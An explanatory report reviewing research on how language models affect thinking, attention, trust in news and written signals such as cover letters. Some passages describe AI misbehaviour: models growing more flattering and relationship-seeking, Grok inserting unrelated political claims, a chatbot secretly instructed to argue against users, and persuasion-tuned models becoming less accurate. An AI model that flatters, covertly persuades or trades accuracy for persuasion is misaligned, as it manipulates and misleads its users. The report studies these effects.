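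The evidence is strongest for language. When LLMs polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to predict the author's age, gender, politics or personality from them. In a study of perspectives, researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions from international surveys of values a thousand times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those typical of rich Western countries. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Sourati and colleagues report that efforts to make models more varied have shown similar limits.

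In other experiments, participants who wrote with a model researchers had set up to favour one side of a question moved towards that side in a later survey. In creative tasks, people with ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. Inexperienced writers benefited most.

A chatbot can give each person more ideas but leave the group with fewer. Suppose ten people working alone each think of three names for a product, all different, which makes 30. With a chatbot, each comes up with five names, but four of the five are the same for everybody, so the group has only 14 names, the four shared ones and ten others. This is an externality, since each person has more ideas with the tool and so has no reason to give it up.

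Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that a standard style can make coordination easier and protect people from prejudice against their dialect. It may help an immigrant, for example, whose job application no longer reveals imperfect English. Most of these findings concern what models write or what people produce with a model's help. The claim that people go on thinking alike after they stop using a chatbot is much stronger, and Sourati and colleagues say that the long-term studies needed to test it are lacking.

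### Offloading can free effort for harder work

People have worried about handing mental work to tools at least since Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. It may well have done so, but it also made science and law possible. Defenders of LLMs expect a similar trade-off. Rao argues in *Prompting is managing* that prompting a chatbot resembles supervising a junior colleague, as professors and editors routinely do, so researchers should expect users to show less brain activity and feel less attached to each sentence.

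*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) offers some evidence that people use the effort that AI saves them. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. But the survey relied on self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and it asked what AI had let them do that they could not do before, which invites favourable answers.

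Sourati and colleagues reply that earlier tools such as books and search engines supply information that the reader still has to work with, while an LLM can also do the reasoning and write it up. This difference matters most for beginners. A professor can supervise a student's proof because she once learned to write proofs herself. Choudhuri similarly warns that AI can produce skilled work faster than it can reliably judge it, so developers have to judge it themselves. Offloading is therefore easiest to defend when people already have the skill, or no longer need it to check the result, and use the time they save for something worthwhile.

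### What a long-term study would have to show

Claims about lasting harm assume that small effects build up. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes one proposed cycle, in which people who delegate become less able to work alone and so delegate more. But effects can also fade as people learn when to use a tool. A 15-minute experiment cannot show whether effects build up or fade.

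Researchers could recruit 2,000 people who use chatbots every day and pay a random half to stop for six months. They would need about 400 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD, the size of the loss in the second fraction experiment, so many people could drop out without making the study too small. At the end, everyone would take tests of concentration, persistence, checking and skill without AI, and be paid for correct answers. The people who had kept their chatbots would then stop for a month before everyone took the tests again.

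If the heavy users did worse at six months but had caught up a month later, they had probably just been out of practice. A gap that remained would be evidence of lasting harm, and more worrying if it extended to tasks people do not normally give to chatbots. The researchers would also have to test people with AI available, because someone who is slightly worse alone but much better with a chatbot may have gained overall.

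The closest existing record comes from teaching software. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises over ten years, which found that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems a chatbot could easily solve and later remembered less in supervised tests. This is evidence of lost learning, but not of a general loss of persistence or concentration. A six-month trial with adults could not settle what happens to children either, because children may never develop an ability that an adult would only need to refresh. To find out, researchers would have to follow pupils for years, starting before they use chatbots, and keep testing them on work they do alone.

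## Do chatbots and machine-made content take up more of people's time and attention?

Attention is also a matter of how people spend their time. Someone who spends 20 more minutes a day with a chatbot has to take them from something else. Critics fear that companies will design chatbots that are hard to stop using, and that cheap machine-made text, images and video will fill feeds and search results.

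### How much time goes to chatbots?

People spent 48 billion hours in generative AI apps in 2025, 3.6 times as much as in 2024, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower, reported by TechSpot. That is just under 1% of the 5.3 trillion hours they spent in all mobile apps. They spent nearly 2.5 trillion hours on social media, or more than 90 minutes a day for the average mobile user, 9to5Mac reported from the same data. That is about 52 times as much as they spent in AI apps.

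Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Growth may be slowing. If both sets of figures cover the same apps, people spent about 31 billion hours in the second half of 2025, and the projection is only 17% higher. ChatGPT users averaged about 215 minutes a month, or seven minutes a day.

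These are estimates, and figures for mobile apps miss people who use a chatbot in a laptop's browser. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) instead uses estimates of visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Across the countries studied, the average share of the population using them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. This method doesn't measure how long people spend on the sites, and it misses AI built into other software.

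Averages also hide heavy users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. But Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that a quarter of South Korean teenagers average 2 hours 45 minutes a day on the chatbot zeta. That would average 41 minutes a day across all South Korean teenagers, including non-users. Such a high figure from a consultancy needs confirmation.

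### How a chatbot can hold people's attention

Part of chatbots' appeal may come from how they are trained. Training uses scores from human raters, who usually judge answers in short, separate exchanges, where warmth or flattery makes a good impression. These scores do not measure whether users still benefit after a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggest that this kind of training may explain why models are already sociable and inclined to flatter. They gave 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 the same prompts and scored the answers for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion or signs of personal interest in the user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Another AI model did the scoring, so the trend depends partly on how it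 rated the answers.

Companies can add to this through design. A companion app gives the chatbot a name and a personality, and a chatbot that ends each answer by offering to do more makes it easy to keep chatting.

How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it earns money. Suppose each message costs the company one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it with $19 after sending 100 messages, but only $10 after sending 1,000. If the company instead shows an advert worth two cents with every message, it makes $1 from the first user and $10 from the second. Longer conversations therefore raise advertising profits directly, but raise subscription profits only if they persuade people to sign up or stay. Social media companies have long relied on advertising, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook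 and Instagram to addict children, Geo News reported. Advertising may push chatbots the same way, but that is still a forecast.

### The MIT and OpenAI study

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested some of these design choices in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 adults in the study agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

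People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Conversations may take longer aloud than in writing, so comparing the two voices is fairer. People spent 0.6 minutes (11%) longer a day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, which suggests that tuning a chatbot to be more engaging can slightly increase how long people use it.

Over the four weeks, average loneliness fell by an estimated 0.02 points on a scale of 1 to 4, and time with other people fell by an estimated 0.02 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

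Fang and colleagues found that the participants who talked to ChatGPT longest ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. The analysis adjusted for participants' starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

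The differences between the assigned groups were also small. People with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points (about 0.15 SD) lower on dependence than people using text. However, this comparison holds daily minutes constant, and the voice led people to talk for longer, so it leaves out any harm from the extra minutes.

### A larger trial

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from formal and distant to very eager for a relationship. The researchers created these versions by adjusting the model's internal calculations. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

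In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. People with the warmer versions also reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and their wish for AI companionship in future was about six points stronger. Their emotional health was no better or worse, with a margin of error of only 0.05 SD. These effects were greatest for moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

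Kirk and colleagues also found that, for 23% of people, scores for wanting the AI rose over the month while scores for liking it fell. That figure is hard to interpret because both scores are unreliable, so some people would show this pattern by chance. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one.

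The researchers set the number and length of the sessions, so the trial shows what people felt but not how much time they would have chosen to spend. It also mainly compared one chatbot with another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group without a chatbot, assigning people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), this second trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

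### Character.AI

Trials with ordinary adults are a poor guide to what may happen to a distressed teenager. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families sued too, and in late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. American states and foreign regulators also opened investigations, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

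Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the sale, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court must still approve both sales.

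The lawsuits do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, or how often such harm occurs. The sale shows that holding people's attention is not always worth much to a company. The cash part of the winning bid was $24.7 million, or about $1.18 for each of the business's 21 million accounts.

Other companies are adding safeguards for teenagers, though there is little evidence that they work. OpenAI reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway, so to show that the suggestion made a difference, OpenAI would need to compare them with similar conversations that didn't include one. The non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late,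 or not at all, to conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active, which Common Sense Media disputes.

### How much of the web is machine-made?

Cheap content can take up attention even if nobody chooses to use a chatbot. Suppose a website earns one cent per page view. An article that costs $100 to write needs 10,000 views to break even, while one that costs ten cents to generate needs ten. The website can then profit from publishing thousands of pages that hardly anyone wants, and readers have to spend time getting past them.

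In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022, according to the best current estimate. The estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, but it varies widely.

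| Pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many well-connected sites link to it. The least central sites include small businesses and personal pages, many of which get few visitors, so AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online. The estimate also counts pages that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. It covers only text, so it does not measure how much of the video and imagery in people's feeds is machine-made.

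### How detection errors affect the count

Researchers identify AI text with software that looks for patterns typical of it, and the software makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 80 pages correctly and 45 wrongly, so the share will appear to be 12.5% instead of 10%. If the number of pages with AI text later rises to 240, the detector will flag 192 correctly and 38 wrongly, and the share will appear to be 23% instead of 24%. The detector therefore overstates the share when AI text is rare and understates its growth.

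If both error rates are known, the true share is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the second example, this gives (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.24. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and tested detection on text of known origin. One of their two detectors caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on pages with English. The accuracy of the corrected figures depends on these error rates, which may change as models write differently.

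A study that Visokay and colleagues cite found signs of AI in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. Another study, by the company Graphite, found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Even so, the AI share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join or replace older ones that people wrote.

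### Was attention already declining?

A columnist in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, argues that social media has damaged attention spans and that AI is "not the real culprit". The columnist thinks that chatbots can help people who still concentrate well, but that distracted people use them to avoid thinking.

The timing supports part of this argument. Average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, and reading scores fell by 28, according to Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). The decline began before ChatGPT, and the 2022 tests already showed an unprecedented drop, but LLMs may have added to it since. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, blames the decline on shorter attention spans, excessive AI use and a teacher shortage.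 PISA scores alone cannot separate these causes, and a student may read badly for reasons unrelated to attention.

Social media also appears to be adding more to people's screen time than AI apps are. Time on social media grew by about 5% in 2025, which would be roughly 120 billion hours, while time on AI apps grew by about 35 billion hours. But time spent is a poor measure of a chatbot's effect on thinking, since a student needs only one minute to get an essay that would have taken two hours to write.

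### Does chatbot time replace scrolling?

The best evidence on what chatbots displace comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), a study of browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing but didn't change the time spent on productive tasks, such as education and job searches. Time fell most on sites that a chatbot can replace, such as search engines and news. The researchers infer that people got more done in the same time and had more left for leisure. More chatbot time could be an improvement if it replaced scrolling through short videos, but these findings suggest that chatbots mostly replace other kinds of browsing.

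Households that adopted ChatGPT may have differed from others in many ways, so Blank and colleagues relied on what people browsed in 2021. Households that spent more time that year on tasks ChatGPT can do were more likely to adopt it later, and the researchers attributed later differences in these households' browsing to ChatGPT.

The estimate is suspiciously large, with adopters' leisure browsing rising to about 4.5 times its previous level. A household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method therefore multiplies any difference in browsing between households one standard deviation apart by about 40 (1 divided by 0.025). If leisure browsing had grown about 4% more in the higher-scoring households for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT, that alone could produce the whole estimate. The data also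 leave out phones, where people do much of their scrolling, so some of the increase may be leisure that moved from phone to computer.

Blank and colleagues count the extra leisure as a gain, and for many people it will be. But people may spend some of it on platforms such as TikTok, which many of the students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues would have paid to remove from their whole campus. A chatbot that saves someone an hour of searching could therefore increase the time they spend on social media.

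## Do language models make people trust information less?

Trust in the news has fallen while chatbots have spread, and critics of LLMs link the two. But losing trust in a source is harmful only if the source is trustworthy, and trusting an unreliable source is also harmful.

| | The information is true | The information is false |
|---|---|---|
| **People believe it** | Gain: a parent follows a chatbot's correct advice about a child's fever | Loss: a claimant misses a payment because a chatbot gave last year's rules as current |
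| **People doubt it** | Loss: voters dismiss a genuine recording of a minister because AI could have made it | Gain: listeners ignore a faked recording of a diplomat insulting them |

Surveys of whether people trust the news cannot show whether a fall in trust comes from general doubt or from people getting better at spotting fakes. Suppose a reader sees 80 true reports and 20 false ones, and believes 72 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. She believes 80 reports and judges 84 correctly (the 72 true ones she believes and the 12 false ones she rejects). If fear of fakes makes her doubt everything a little more, she might believe 64 true reports and 6 false ones, and judge 78 correctly. If she instead learns to spot fakes, she might believe 69 true reports and 1 false one, and judge 88 correctly. In both cases the number of reports she believes falls from 80 to 70, but she is worse informed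 in the first case and better informed in the second.

### How accurate are chatbots about the news?

The largest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs and assessed the answers. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

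The 45% is the share of answers with significant problems of any kind, though it is often taken as the share that were false. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems. The chatbots were also improving. The EBU reported that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025.

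The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences. They also did not put the same questions to a search engine or a newspaper, so the test does not show whether people who switch to chatbots end up worse informed. The figures are also getting old. The EBU was still quoting them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and more recent evidence comes from other organisations.

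In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reported that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported for NPR that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. This matters because people see those summaries whether or not they have chosen to use AI.

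Chatbots did worse in other tests. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked them about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. The charity then put 22 questions about British public life to leading models every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some models gave old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, similarly describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context, and so can make a conspiracy theory look respectable.

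An outdated benefit rule is harder to notice than a wild invention because it was once true. Users also seem to check little. In a survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to the links. The main danger in chatbot answers about news is therefore that people will believe the remaining errors. But the NPR test suggests that people who switch from a search engine to a chatbot will be better informed on questions about well-known propaganda.

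### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

LLMs also help people who try to deceive others. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian group appears to have controlled a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. Its staff in Latin America were real people who produced most of its material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a voice presented as the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La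 Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

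OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, its highest ratings so far. The ratings reflect how far a story travelled, for example whether it provoked fact-checks and official denials. They do not measure how many people believed it. A denial shows that officials were worried about a rumour, but a poll of La Paz residents would be stronger evidence of belief.

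OpenAI also sees only the operators who use its products and get caught, so nobody knows how typical these two campaigns are. At the other extreme, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no sign that a China-linked campaign against American data centres had spread beyond its own accounts. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in doubt. OpenAI wrote that the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI saved the operators work, but they still needed staff, a front organisation and editors willing to publish their material.

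### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, because a politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. That excuse is hard to believe if one recording in 1,000 is fake, but if 300 in 1,000 are, a sensible listener who cannot tell real recordings from fake ones has to take it seriously, even when the recording is real. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend.

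Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true reports misinformation. In five survey experiments, published in 2024, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by different responses from the politician. Politicians who called the report misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. This tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media.

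This is good evidence that the dividend exists, but it doesn't depend on AI, since politicians could call a written report fake long before ChatGPT. AI matters more for video, which people in these experiments still mostly accepted. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so false claims that a real video is fake may work better today. LLMs are also only part of this problem, because they can write the script for a fake recording, but other kinds of AI usually produce the voice or the picture.

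### How persuasive are chatbots?

A chatbot could also mislead people by arguing with them. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those claims were obvious to users, but a company that wanted to influence people could make its chatbot's claims harder to notice.

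In experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade people are very good at it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven leading models on two political issues and found that they shifted people's attitudes more than standard campaign adverts did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots also got them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so how much people's survey answers shift is a poor guide to what they will do.

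*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Further training to persuade made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would turn a 10-point shift in people's opinions into a shift of about 15 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

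These methods worked by getting models to include more information in their arguments, and whenever they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. This is probably because a model has a limited number of strong, true points to make, and if it keeps adding facts, it will start to include doubtful ones. This is a problem for trust because the most persuasive chatbots in the experiments were also the least accurate.

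But almost all of this evidence comes from studies that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that resembled ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

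Eight weeks of secret persuasion by a modified chatbot shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers also had some of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot hold a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign changed support by about one percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

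| | Secret persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret group never came across the subject, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. This rarity does not fully explain the small effect, because the estimated shift was still only 0.068 SD among people who did encounter the assigned argument. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument.

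Some users also noticed the chatbot's bias. People in the secret group rated it 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they said they trusted it about as much. This loss of confidence was justified because the chatbot was biased.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not use the kind of persuasion training that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But they also made persuasion easier by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Election questions made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late September 2026. The estimated one-point shift could decide a close election, but its margin of error runs from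 −1.6 to 3.7 points.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

LLMs' ability to persuade can also make people better informed. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An LLM then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and rated almost all of them true, so a chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate.

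Later trials support the result. Across nine of them, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. That would take someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the arguments, and it does not require special faith in machines.

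This finding has limits outside the laboratory. A 20% fall takes someone who is 80% sure of a theory down to 64%, so they still believe it. The researchers also recruited the believers and told the model to change their minds, whereas few people at home ask a chatbot to talk them out of something. If the Velez experiment is a reason to dismiss the danger of political persuasion, it is also a reason to doubt that the debunking effect carries over in full to everyday use, because both depend on people having a long conversation that they seldom choose to have.

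Fact-checking is more promising in this respect, because people do ask chatbots whether something they have read is true. A person who hears that Ukraine bombed the monastery and asks a chatbot will probably get a correction within seconds. Chatbots are weaker on new rumours that nobody has investigated, because they rely on professional reporters and fact-checkers to do that.

### Who pays for the reporting?

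Publishers have tolerated search engines because search results send readers to their sites, where they may see an advert, subscribe or donate. Chatbots that answer questions directly take those visits away, which in Chan's model can make costly information unsustainable on the open web. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that chatbots would then have less information to draw on. Reference sites such as Wikipedia could also lose donations, because they find donors among their visitors. These arguments describe what could happen and are not measurements, but they are consistent with the finding by Blank and colleagues that households spent less time on news sites after adopting ChatGPT.

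The survey in which a quarter of ChatGPT users said they clicked on links also suggests this loss, and probably understates it, since a person who clicks on one link a month can truthfully say yes. The shift is far from complete, however. One in five people in Britain now use AI to get news, but the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

Chatbots depend on publishers for credibility as well as for facts. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes a survey in which people's trust in an AI answer depended on the news organisations it cited. A chatbot can benefit from a newspaper's reputation without sending it any readers. It can also damage a publisher's reputation. If it wrongly attributes a false statement to the BBC, some readers will blame the BBC. Columbia Journalism Review tested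 eight AI search engines in 2025 and found all of them bad at citing news (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*).

Licensing deals could replace some of the lost income. Sadeddine and colleagues cite OpenAI's five-year agreement, worth an estimated $250 million, with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. But a local newspaper or a blogger can hardly negotiate with every AI company, so small publishers may lose the most. In many towns, a small publisher is the only one that sends a reporter to council meetings.

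### Did LLMs cause the fall in trust?

No published study has traced the fall in trust in news to LLMs, and most of the timing does not fit that explanation. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asks people in dozens of countries every year whether they trust the news. Advanced Television reported that only 37% did in 2026, the lowest figure since 2015, while 10% used chatbots for news. In the institute's earlier surveys, trust fell from 44% in 2021 to 42% in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It then stayed at 40% from 2023 to 2025, while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots.

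The decline goes back much further in the United States. Gallup, a polling company, found that 72% of American adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976. By September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, the share had fallen to 34%.

AI may have contributed to the past year's drop in trust from 40% to 37%. The 10% of people who get news from chatbots are unlikely to account for all of it, because their trust would have had to fall by about 30 percentage points (3 divided by 0.10). But fakes and machine-made articles also reach people who do not use chatbots, so AI could have had a wider effect. Wars, elections and changes in social media could also have affected trust, and a yearly average cannot separate these effects from AI's.

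Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. They showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. That group's trust in news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung also fell. This is direct evidence that learning about AI fakes can lower trust in reliable sources, at least slightly and for a short time.

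Yet the same readers visited the newspaper's website more, with daily visits up by about 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, they were about 1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions. The researchers argue that a newspaper with a record of checking its pictures becomes more useful as fakes multiply, even to readers who have grown more suspicious of everything. But these people already read a serious newspaper, and many subscribed to it. Someone who gets news mainly from social media has no such source to return to, and might respond to the same warning by believing nothing.

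## Are language models undermining institutions that rely on written work?

Employers, scientific journals, courts and universities also often decide whom to trust by reading something the person has written. A good cover letter is useful to an employer only as evidence that the applicant made an effort and has some understanding of the job. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, meaning that it is informative because it is harder for some people to produce than for others.

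### How a letter sorts applicants

Suppose ten strong and ten weak applicants want a job worth $300 to whoever gets it. The employer picks at random among those who send a letter tailored to the job. A strong applicant understands the work and can write one in an hour, which costs $10 of their time. A weak applicant needs five hours, which cost $50.

If only the strong applicants write letters, each has a one-in-ten chance of the job. That chance is worth $30, which is more than the letter costs them. A weak applicant who also wrote one would spend $50 for a one-in-eleven chance, worth about $27. Weak applicants therefore don't write, and the employer always hires a strong worker.

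A chatbot then cuts the cost of a letter to $1 for everybody. All 20 applicants now send one, because a one-in-twenty chance of getting the job is worth $15. The employer learns nothing from the letters, so it hires a weak worker half the time. If a strong worker is worth $1,000 to the employer and a weak one $400, the average value of a hire falls from $1,000 to $700. A strong applicant gains nothing by writing a letter without the chatbot, because the employer can't tell the difference.

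The applicants save time. Together they spend $20 on letters instead of $100, which reduces the overall loss from $300 to $220. Strong applicants are still worse off, with an average gain of $14 each instead of $20, while weak applicants go from nothing to $14.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers hire strangers for small online jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

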